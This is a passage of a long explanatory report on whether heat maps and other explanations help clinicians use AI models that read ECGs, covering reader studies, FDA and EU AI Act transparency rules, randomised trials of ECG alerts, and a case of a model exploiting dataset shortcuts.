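The knee experiment in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* is a useful comparison because it used Grad-CAM maps. Twelve radiologists read 240 MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Among the less specialised radiologists who gave their own diagnosis first, accuracy was 77 percent unaided, 84 percent with the AI's answer, and 73 percent with both the answer and a map. When the AI's answer came first, the maps raised accuracy by one or two points. The study was too small for any of these differences to be statistically significant, but the maps significantly increased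 automation bias when radiologists gave their own diagnosis first.

Studies of chest X-rays have had more favourable results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, researchers randomly assigned radiologists to receive either an AI's score or the same score with a heat map, and those with the heat map did better. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports another experiment, in which AI advice with annotations significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency doctors but not of radiologists.

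A mark may help most when it points to something the doctor can recognise but might have overlooked, such as a small spot on the lung. If so, marks would help more with missing P waves than with a weak ventricle. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because radiologists can also recognise knee injuries.

Written explanations have had mixed results as well. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study that compared ways of explaining AI diagnoses of skin diseases, including heat maps, similar images and text from a language model. Digital Health Insights reports that clinicians' accuracy improved by 17.7 percent with the text and 25.8 percent with the AI's prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clinicians tended to resist explanations that conflicted with their own judgment.

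*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a radiology experiment in which doctors did better with a language model's step-by-step reasoning than with no AI. But the model's answers were right 80 percent of the time in that format and 75 percent when it gave a diagnosis without reasons, so some of the benefit may have come from better answers. A study has to keep the answers the same to isolate the effect of an explanation.

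The form of an explanation can also affect clinicians' trust and mental effort without measurably changing their decisions. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reports that 22 physicians trusted and preferred highlighted text, while decision trees required less mental effort. The study found no significant effect on accuracy, but with so few participants it could have missed a modest one.

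### What a randomised trial would measure

In their June 2026 letter *From signal to bedside*, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman responded to the heat-map tests by Arends and colleagues. They separate three kinds of evidence: how accurate the model is, how faithful its explanations are, and how the explanations affect clinical decisions. Arends and colleagues had tested faithfulness. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the effect on decisions remains largely unexplored, and that a tool that helps a little but may mislead "is not neutral".

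In a letter, Bhardwaj and colleagues call for randomised studies in which some clinicians receive only a model's predictions and others also receive explanations. These studies would measure diagnostic accuracy, how well clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy, and how often they override the model's errors. They also call for comparisons in ordinary clinical work to find out whether heat maps change decisions such as admitting a patient or ordering more tests.

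One registered trial comes close to this design. Bauer (2025), in *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*, planned to recruit about 130 physicians and medical students. They would first read ECGs without help, then read more with either a model's probability of infarction alone or that probability plus a Grad-CAM map. The registration dates from October 2025 and contains no results.

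The trial's two main outcomes are accuracy and how closely a participant's estimate matches the model's. Agreement is good only when the model is right, so the second outcome would be much more informative if Bauer reported it separately for right and wrong predictions. A result for Grad-CAM also might not apply to other heat maps. *Unlocking the black box* (2026) describes three methods that marked different regions of the same ECG for the same network, and its researchers have not yet tested the maps with clinicians.

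To measure how well clinicians handle a model's errors, a trial needs to record how often they reject its wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones. A useful explanation raises the first rate without raising the second. If both rise, the explanation has only made clinicians more sceptical.

Confidence needs its own score, such as the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

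For each of $N$ patients, $p_i$ is the clinician's estimated probability of an infarct, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient has one and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A clinician who gives a healthy patient a 60 percent chance of an infarct adds 0.36 to the sum, and one who gives 90 percent adds 0.81. The score would therefore get worse if explanations made clinicians more certain of their mistakes, even if no diagnoses changed.

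Such a trial also needs enough wrong answers from the model. If the model is right 90 percent of the time and each participant reads 20 ECGs, each will see about two errors, so a group of 50 will see about 100. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in overrides from 50 to 60 percent, each group would need to see roughly 385 errors, and more if some participants are consistently better at spotting them. Researchers can add errors, but participants may then notice that the model is unreliable and become more careful than they would be at work.

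Another group could receive heat maps from other patients' ECGs, which would contain no information about the patient being assessed. If these clinicians followed the model as readily as those with genuine maps, the maps' effect would come from persuasion.

A trial on weak ventricles would need a different outcome, such as which flagged patients clinicians send for an ultrasound scan. A good explanation would help clinicians avoid scans for false alarms without missing patients who have the condition. If explanations led clinicians to scan everyone the model flagged, that would count as a success in a study of adoption, even though the explanations had not helped clinicians tell true alarms from false ones.

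## Do regulators require an explanation?

Neither US nor EU law requires the maker of an ECG model to explain each prediction to clinicians. Regulators mostly want facts about the product, such as its purpose, its accuracy and the patients whose data its developers used. The EU's AI Act requires somewhat more, but the relevant articles do not apply to most medical devices until August 2028, and even then they seem to allow manufacturers to offer no explanation.

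Regulators use the word "transparency" for two kinds of information. One is disclosure about the product, such as a statement in the manual that a model detects 84.5 percent of patients with a low ejection fraction. This information is the same for every patient. The other is an explanation of a single prediction, such as a report that the software flagged a patient because the QRS complex was wide. Disclosure helps a hospital decide whether to buy the model. A doctor who gets a surprising alert can also use it to learn how often such alerts are right, but not whether electrical noise in an ambulance recording triggered this one.

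None of the rules depends on a model's architecture, so they treat transformers and convolutional networks alike.

### The exemption that ECG models cannot use

US law does contain a condition about reasons. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the final guidance of 29 January 2026, sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

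1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

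Even a perfect explanation of every prediction would not exempt an ECG model from FDA review, because software has to meet all four conditions and every model that reads an ECG fails the first. FDA counts the ECG waveform and the QRS complex as patterns, and software that analyses either is a device even if it only measures heart rate. Five consecutive intervals between heartbeats, taken from a monitor recording in the patient's file, are also a pattern. The fourth condition, which requires that clinicians can check the software, therefore doesn't give manufacturers an incentive to make ECG models interpretable.

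Changing the form of the input would do little to exempt a model from device regulation. PULSE and similar language models read the ECG as a picture, but FDA also treats a picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, regardless of why someone took it. Software that uses written findings has a better chance of exemption. If a clinician has written on an ECG report that the patient shows signs of atrial fibrillation, that sentence is medical information, and exempt software could use it to list treatment options. However, in one FDA example, software that combines reported ST elevation with blood tests to identify a possible infarction is a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision.

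Suppose a cleared ECG model reports a probable weak ventricle, and a second program combines this with the patient's record to list possible next steps. FDA generally accepts the output of a legally marketed device as medical information if the second program uses it in line with the device's labelling. The second program could then be exempt if clinicians can review its basis. It would have to show that it used the ECG result and which guideline it applied, but apparently not how the ECG model reached that result, even though that model is the opaque part of the system.

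### What counts as a reviewable basis

The FDA's guidance on meeting the fourth condition still shows what the agency considers an adequate explanation of a software recommendation. Most of it concerns disclosure. The software or its labelling should state the intended purpose, users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data behind the algorithm represent their own patients.

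Only one of the main recommendations concerns the individual patient. The output should include relevant information about that patient and point out problems such as missing or corrupted data. FDA adds that professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. This is easy for a program that follows a guideline but not for a neural network that has learned its own criteria.

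One of FDA's examples describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and that learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinical sites. The software fails the fourth condition because it doesn't disclose its inputs adequately, and because clinicians can't tell whether the validation data were independent and have no information on "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". This is probably the closest that regulators come in US guidance to asking for an explanation of a single prediction, although a manufacturer might argue that a general list of important variables would be enough.

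Software that fails the condition is regulated as a device, and the manufacturer can still sell it once it meets the device rules. The exemption therefore gives manufacturers an incentive to make software reviewable, but US law still allows opaque software under FDA supervision.

FDA also says that software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It notes that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. FDA therefore does not treat an available explanation as a sufficient safeguard when a heart attack is suspected.

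The 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that had drawn criticism. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the revision as keeping many existing policies. The changes did not benefit ECG models. FDA will not enforce the device rules when otherwise exempt software gives only one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, but this policy does not cover software that makes a definitive diagnosis from waveform data.

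### Draft guidance, final guidance and principles

Because ECG models are devices, FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices matters more to their makers. The most relevant document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers what a manufacturer should submit and how it should manage the device afterwards. FDA still marks it as a draft that is "not for implementation" and has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, the lower of two priority levels.

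According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the draft recommends that manufacturers document how they validated performance and how they manage risks, and that their labelling clearly explain what the AI does, what its limits are and how to use it. A leaflet could provide this explanation of the product without mentioning any individual patient's ECG.

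FDA also issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans on 18 August 2025, as Yoo (2025) reports in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes how it intends to modify an AI device and test the changes, so that it does not need a new submission for each one. A manufacturer that retrained its model and checked only the accuracy could unknowingly change the heat maps it shows clinicians as explanations. When Arends and colleagues trained ten networks on the same task, the networks were similarly accurate but their maps often differed.

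*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* is the document that deals most directly with explanations. FDA wrote this set of principles with Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The three regulators define a model's "logic" as information about how it reached a result, and "explainability" as the degree to which a person can understand an account of that logic. Their definition of transparency includes both.

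They describe it as good practice for manufacturers to characterise the training and test data, summarise clinical studies, and report known biases, failure modes and patient groups that the data represent poorly. The recommendation to explain the device's logic is weaker, describing this as "valuable" when the information is "available and easily understood".

For older ECG software that applies fixed thresholds, a manufacturer could meet that standard by printing the thresholds. A transformer's logic is generally neither available nor easy to understand, so the regulators ask for little in the case where clinicians know least about how the device works. The qualification is still sensible in one respect, because a stronger demand could push manufacturers to add explanations without ever testing their faithfulness.

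The MHRA published the UK's official version, *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, on 13 June 2024. It is guidance in the UK too, so a British hospital cannot use these principles to compel an explanation of individual predictions. It could require one in its purchasing contract instead.

### What FDA's files on cleared products contain

In August 2023, FDA created a device type that suits models whose outputs nobody can explain. It did so for Viz HCM, which looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. The type, called "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software", covers software that suggests a patient may have one particular condition, in order to prompt further testing. The software "is not intended to provide diagnostic quality output", and the type excludes arrhythmia detection.

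This definition does not require clinicians to understand why the software raised an alert, because another test will settle whether the patient has the disease. For a weak ventricle, that test is an echocardiogram. It can correct a false alarm but does not show why the model raised it, and it does not help a patient whom the model missed and nobody sends for a scan.

The definition refers only to "machine learning techniques", which could mean a convolutional network or a transformer. A clinician therefore cannot tell from a product's device type which one it contains.

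The public files for three products of this type show what the evidence and output can look like:

| Product | What it looks for | What the public file describes |
|---|---|---|
| Viz HCM | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | The user can view the ECG and the analysis results |
| Anumana's low ejection fraction algorithm | Ejection fraction of 40 percent or less | A binary result |
| Tempus ECG-AF | Risk of atrial fibrillation within 12 months | Sensitivity and specificity in past patients |

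Innolitics' *DEN230003* (2023), a regulatory consultancy's copy of the Viz HCM file, adds two limits on the software's use. It is not for patients with pacemakers, and it must not be used to rule out hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. A cardiologist can check the displayed ECG for familiar signs of thickened heart muscle, but the trace alone does not show which of them, if any, the model used.

Anumana's product is the clearest example of one that gives a result without explaining it. The FDA cleared the first version on 28 September 2023 (FDA, 2023) and a later one on 28 July 2025 (FDA, 2025). According to Innolitics, the later version analyses at least ten seconds of voltages from a standard ECG and returns a binary result, which clinicians can read in the patient's electronic record. A result like this, without an explanation, is at level 0 on the scale that Arends and colleagues proposed.

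The file on the 2023 version gives more detail about the training data. The developers took ECGs from a Mayo Clinic database and paired each patient's earliest suitable echocardiogram with the ECG closest in time, at most two weeks apart (Innolitics, 2023). An ejection fraction of 40 percent or less counted as disease. A doctor who knows this can correctly interpret a positive result as a sign of a low ejection fraction rather than of heart failure in general, but still can't tell what in the patient's ECG led to that result.

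The FDA cleared Tempus ECG-AF on 21 June 2024. Innolitics' *K233549* (2024) describes the evidence, a retrospective cohort study that used existing medical records to measure how well the model identified patients at risk of atrial fibrillation within a year. MPO's *FDA OKs Tempus ECG-AF, AI-Based Algorithm to Identify AFib Risk* (2024) reports that the product is for people aged 65 and over with no known atrial fibrillation. An explanation would be especially hard to check here, because the trace may look normal and the arrhythmia may not yet have occurred.

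A study of sensitivity and specificity can show that such a model finds patients at risk, but not whether clinicians understand the result or would benefit from knowing more about it.

Manufacturers of later products have little reason to add explanations, because most use a route called 510(k), in which FDA decides whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA applied this standard to Tempus's low ejection fraction product. If the earlier device shows clinicians only a result, a competitor can probably do the same, while adding a heat map would give FDA more to ask about. FDA continues to clear products of this type, including an Anumana algorithm in April 2026 for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart (FDA, 2026).

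### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Most of the duties in the AI Act concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

Most ECG models become high-risk through Article 6(1). It covers any AI system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Medical Device Regulation is one of the listed laws. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, where an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine the manufacturer's evidence.

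Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks, relevant information about its data and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

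How much this requires depends on what it means to interpret an output. On a narrow reading, a cardiologist can interpret "positive for low ejection fraction" if they know what the label means and how often a positive result is correct. On a broad reading, they also need to know what in the ECG produced the result. The narrow reading fits the text better, because the list of instructions consists mostly of facts about the product, and the words "where applicable" would be strange if every system had to come with an explanation of its outputs. A court or a technical standard could still adopt a broader reading.

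Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account when they are available, but it does not require providers to supply them.

Article 14 does not guarantee that clinicians will override the system when it is wrong. A doctor who can reject a false infarct alert may still accept it, as many readers in the Siena experiment accepted wrong advice. An explanation could help a provider comply with the article if it made errors easier to spot, but the provider would need to show that it does.

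### Which date applies to an ECG model

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. It sets two dates:

| Reason the system is high-risk | Date | Typical ECG example |
|---|---|---|
| It falls under a product law in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Software that flags a weak ventricle |
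| It has a use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency |

The later date applies to most ECG models and covers Articles 13 and 14. In December 2026, a manufacturer selling such a model in the EU must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which requires instructions describing the device's purpose, performance and remaining risks. The manufacturer does not yet have to meet the AI Act's transparency duties.

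Some devices may belong in both rows, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a model that reads ECGs from people with chest pain and decides who is seen first could fall under both Annex III and the device rules. Under the amendment, the provider of such a system follows the assessment procedure in the product law. The amendment sets no separate starting date for systems in both categories, so a cautious manufacturer would plan for the earlier of the two dates.

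Manufacturers can combine much of the work of complying with the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. The official guidance on the overlap is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers from June 2025. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) summarises its main points. The AI Act does not change a device's class under the Medical Device Regulation, and manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system and technical documents as long as these cover both sets of requirements. The guidance is older than the amendment, so the amendment's dates override any in the guidance.

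Two parts of the amendment could reduce what ECG manufacturers have to do even in 2028. The first lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15, among others, where a product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. If it decided that the device rules on instructions were equivalent to Article 13, manufacturers might have no extra transparency duties, although the amendment forbids any reduction in overall protection.

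The second is an exemption for older products. A model on the EU market before the deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the manufacturer can keep selling new copies of the same version. A company could therefore release an ECG model in July 2028 and sell it for years without meeting Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this could affect public hospitals if they count as public authorities. Retraining might count as a significant change, which could discourage a company from correcting a model that uses a shortcut.

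In March 2026, the European Parliament supported moving the device rules to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, but the final amendment moved only the machinery rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. If that became law, Articles 13 and 14 in their present form might never apply to ECG models.

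Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A course on how often a model is wrong, and for which patients, would be an obvious way for a hospital to comply.

### A patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only one of these provisions that gives a person a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

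The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, but not those that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Screening for a weak ventricle is not on the list, so a patient whom an ECG model flags for that condition would have no right to an explanation under the article. Other laws and medical ethics may still require the doctor to explain the decision.

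The answer could be different in an emergency department. Suppose triage software gives a patient with chest pain a low priority, a nurse follows the ranking, and the patient suffers a larger infarct while waiting. The patient could ask the hospital how the software affected the decision and what else the nurse considered. The hospital might reply that the software ranked the ECG as low risk, that the patient's blood pressure was normal, and that the nurse had no reason to overrule the ranking. This reply explains the decision but not why the model ranked the ECG as low risk.

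The amendment left Article 86 unchanged and postponed only the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect until the Annex III classification rules take effect in December 2027.

### Would a heat map be enough?

No rule discussed here specifically requires a heat map, and a map alone would satisfy none of them:

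| Rule | Information about the product | Information about one prediction | What a heat map would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption, fourth condition | Purpose, inputs, data and validation | How the logic applied to the patient; key variables | Nothing for an ECG model, which fails the first condition |
| US, Canadian and UK principles | Purpose, performance, data and limits | The logic, if available and easily understood | Possibly the logic, if the map is faithful |
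| AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy, risks and data | Any explanation features the system has | A feature that the instructions must describe |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Capacities and limits | Interpretation tools, if available | An aid to oversight, if it helps people notice errors |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Very little |

A map fits the regulators' definition of logic only if it shows how the model reached its result. Grad-CAM did poorly on this in Arends and colleagues' perturbation test, so a manufacturer who presented a Grad-CAM map as the model's logic could misinform clinicians. The map might also fail the requirement to be easy to understand, because a highlight does not identify the feature that mattered.

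Adding a heat map could create more work for the manufacturer under Article 13, because the instructions should then describe what the map can and cannot show. A product that returns only "positive" has no explanation feature to describe.

Article 14 is harder to satisfy with heat maps, because it mentions automation bias. Grad-CAM maps increased that bias in the knee experiment by Cabitza and colleagues. A manufacturer who used similar maps to show that clinicians can oversee an ECG model would need evidence that the maps do not have the same effect.

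None of these texts sets a minimum score for how faithfully an explanation matches the model's computation, or prescribes a test such as replacing the highlighted part of the ECG. European standards bodies have yet to finish the technical standards for high-risk systems, which could include either. Until then, a manufacturer can display an attractive map without meeting any specific legal threshold for faithfulness, although general rules against misleading claims about medical devices still apply.

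## Can testing replace explanation?

Testing can show that an opaque ECG model helps patients. In one large trial, fewer hospital patients died when their doctors received a model's alerts. But tests are much worse at showing why a model works, so they give little warning of where it will fail. Regulators already let manufacturers sell ECG models based on test results, without explaining individual predictions.

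### Rudin, Ghassemi and London

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can read directly. The argument rests on these premises:

1. People who make high-stakes decisions need to be able to check the reasoning behind them.
2. A separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the black box in every case, it could replace it.
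3. An interpretable model is often just as accurate, especially when its inputs already mean something, as age and blood pressure do.

Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for such a decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

Rudin's premise about accuracy is her weakest for ECGs. A single voltage means very little on its own, and Patlatzoglou and colleagues found that strictly interpretable models were clearly worse at estimating age, sex and risk of death. Her premise about faithfulness is sound but supports less than it seems to, since an explanation that is sometimes wrong could still help an engineer find the hum of an ambulance ECG machine. Her conclusion holds despite both objections because it applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists, and establishing that requires building the model and comparing the two.

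In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that a doctor cannot use a heat map to decide whether to trust a model's prediction for an individual patient. The map shows where the important signal is, but the doctor has to work out what about it mattered, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. The method that produces the map is also imperfect, and its error rate for that patient is unknown. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely instead on thorough validation, both inside and outside the hospital that developed the model, and keep explanations for developers and auditors who look for faults across many cases.

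The ECG evidence supports their criticism of explanations. In the Siena experiment, readers rated faulty explanations about as highly as correct ones. But validation gives an average error rate, and a doctor with an unusually noisy trace can't tell whether that average applies. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* adds that developers cannot use performance figures alone to distinguish a model that detects clinical patterns from one that exploits peculiarities of a dataset, because both can score well on that dataset.

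In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London compares AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody fully understands how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also misled doctors. Careful evidence that a treatment works is what justifies using it, so London argues that preferring an explainable model to a more accurate one could harm patients.

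The comparison is weak in one respect, because a lithium tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, whereas the input to an ECG model changes with the recording machine, its noise filters and the placement of the electrodes. The supplier may also retrain the model. A trial of one version in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the next hospital than a drug trial would be. London partly allows for this by limiting each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

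Durán and Jongsma (2021) similarly argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque model's output if the model has proved reliable, but that this does not by itself justify acting on it. The EAGLE clinician whose patient had end-stage liver failure faced this situation, since a correct alert about the heart would not have settled what to do.

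These writers all require a model to be tested, but they disagree about what else a doctor or hospital needs once it has passed.

### An alert that reduced deaths

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a deep-learning model that estimates a patient's risk of dying. The trial included 15,965 patients under 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. The researchers randomised individual patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, so one physician could have patients in both groups.

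For patients in the intervention group, physicians received an AI report, plus a warning if the ECG's risk score was higher than 95 percent of scores in a reference population. About one in ten emergency and hospital patients scored that high.

Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of the intervention group and 4.3 percent of the control group had died, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true reduction in the death rate could be anywhere from 1 to 30 percent. The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69), as expected if the warnings caused it. Those patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group.

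Among high-risk patients, 0.2 percent of the intervention group died of cardiac causes, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group, a difference that looks implausibly large. If about one patient in ten was at high risk, that is roughly two deaths against 19, and such small numbers can easily exaggerate an effect. In the control group, high scores were also strongly associated with deaths from sepsis and cancer, so the model did not specifically detect heart disease. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know exactly how the alerts reduced mortality.

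The trial's abstract mentions the report and warnings but no reasons for individual scores. The trial compared alerts with no alerts, so it cannot show whether giving reasons would have saved more or fewer patients.

It also leaves Rudin's question open. The risk score correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and an early warning score that hospitals already calculate from vital signs. A simple alert based on those three might have achieved some of the same benefit. Testing this would require a trial with another group whose doctors received alerts from an interpretable model. Ideally, independent researchers would run it, since many members of the original team could profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

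### Finding weak ventricles

EAGLE, the primary care trial of a convolutional network, randomised 120 care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals (*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, 2021). The 181 clinicians in one group had access to the AI results, and the 177 in the other gave usual care.

The emails and reports that Barry describes did not tell the first group what in a patient's ECG had led to the result.

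Two later trials also looked for low ejection fraction. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) covered hospital patients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. An on-screen alert told those doctors that a patient was at high risk. The other trial covered women in Nigeria during or after pregnancy. These are the shares of patients with a new diagnosis, mostly defined as an ejection fraction of 50 percent or less:

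| Trial | Patients | With AI | Without AI | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, US | 22,641 | 2.1% | 1.6% | Odds ratio 1.32 (1.01–1.61) |
| Hospital patients, Taiwan | 13,631 | 1.5% | 1.1% | Hazard ratio 1.50 (1.11–2.03) |
| Pregnancy and after, Nigeria | 1,195 | 4.1% | 2.0% | Odds ratio 2.12 (1.05–4.27) |

The alerts seem to have worked in different ways. In EAGLE, 49.6 percent of flagged patients had an echocardiogram when their clinicians received the result, compared with 38.1 percent in the control group, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. Among those scanned, the share with an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less was almost the same in both groups (22.1 and 22.7 percent). The alerts found more of these patients because clinicians ordered more scans, which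 they can do without knowing what the network detected.

In Taiwan, doctors who received alerts scanned slightly fewer of their high-risk patients than doctors who did not (231 of 629, against 248 of 583), but a larger share of their scans showed a low ejection fraction (34.2 against 20.2 percent). The alert marked all these patients as high-risk, so it alone cannot explain how doctors chose which of them to scan. Doctors who received alerts also consulted cardiologists more often (29.3 against 23.5 percent), so cardiologists may have helped them choose. The researchers added the analysis of consultations after the trial, so this explanation is tentative.

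The Nigerian result is harder to attribute to AI because every woman in the intervention group had an echocardiogram at the start, which would have found more disease regardless of the model's output.

Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled all three trials in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. AI screening raised the rate of new diagnoses by 36 percent, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. They rate the certainty of this evidence as high in their text but low in their table, where they marked it down partly because clinicians knew which patients had AI results. The lower rating seems fairer.

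More diagnoses also do not guarantee healthier patients. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese hospital trial was designed to show a benefit to patients. In the Taiwanese trial, deaths within 30 days did not differ between the groups (hazard ratio 1.00), although a month is a short time for heart failure treatment to affect survival.

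In the ARISE trial, AI alerts for heart attacks shortened the median time from arrival to opening the blocked artery from 96 to 82 minutes, according to the review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*. About 90 percent of the alerts were correct, compared with 13 percent for a conventional program, and this accuracy probably made cardiologists more willing to respond at night. In a larger study, *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (2026), doctors who combined AI-assisted ECGs with bedside ultrasound and their own judgment detected 63.7 percent of blocked arteries that the usual ECG criteria would miss. It is unclear how much of that came from the AI.

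### Trials of transformers

No completed randomised trial appears to have tested an ECG transformer against usual care, and HEART-AI may be the first to do so. It uses a version of EchoNext, a model for structural heart disease, whose developers trained it with the self-supervised transformer from *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*. Clinicians in the intervention group will receive risk scores, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. The researchers expect diagnoses within 90 days to double, according to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

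Another trial is testing EchoNext in eight emergency departments and is due to end in 2026. EchoNext's developer, Pierre Elias, told Physics World that even after reading more than 10,000 ECGs, a cardiologist cannot see in a trace what the model detects. He responds to this limitation with clinical evidence, much as London would recommend.

Until results from such trials are available, the evidence for transformers consists mainly of tests on stored recordings, which vary in quality. The self-supervised transformer behind HEART-AI reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on 11 outside datasets. Another transformer, ECG-DETR, classified heartbeats with more than 99 percent accuracy, but *Transformer models in cardiovascular medicine* warns that its cross-validation was not an independent test on new patients. If one person's heartbeats appear in both the training and test data, a model can score well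 by recognising the person.

### A shortcut from cause to discovery

A model can also pass a test on new patients for the wrong reason. The best-documented example comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a convolutional network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York but only 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health.

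This difference created the shortcut, because a network that could recognise a Mount Sinai image could assign it a high risk of pneumonia without using any information from the lungs. The researchers calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.861.

The network reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on patients from a third system, in Indiana. An ordinary validation study could have ended with the first result and missed the drop.

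The outside test revealed the problem but not its cause, so the researchers trained another network to identify which hospital each X-ray came from. It was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Heat maps for this network highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place a metal marker. The maps showed how a network could tell the hospitals apart, but they did not prove that the pneumonia network had used the markers.

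Pooled ECG data can create the same opportunity. If one hospital contributes ECGs mostly from heart attacks and another mostly from routine check-ups, anything that distinguishes their machines' recordings also predicts a heart attack. Pooling diagnoses can also inflate a model's measured performance. HEART-AI's underlying transformer has an AUROC of 0.98, but this figure combines 77 conditions into one ranking, so simply giving common conditions higher scores than rare ones raises it.

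### What ECG models pick up besides disease

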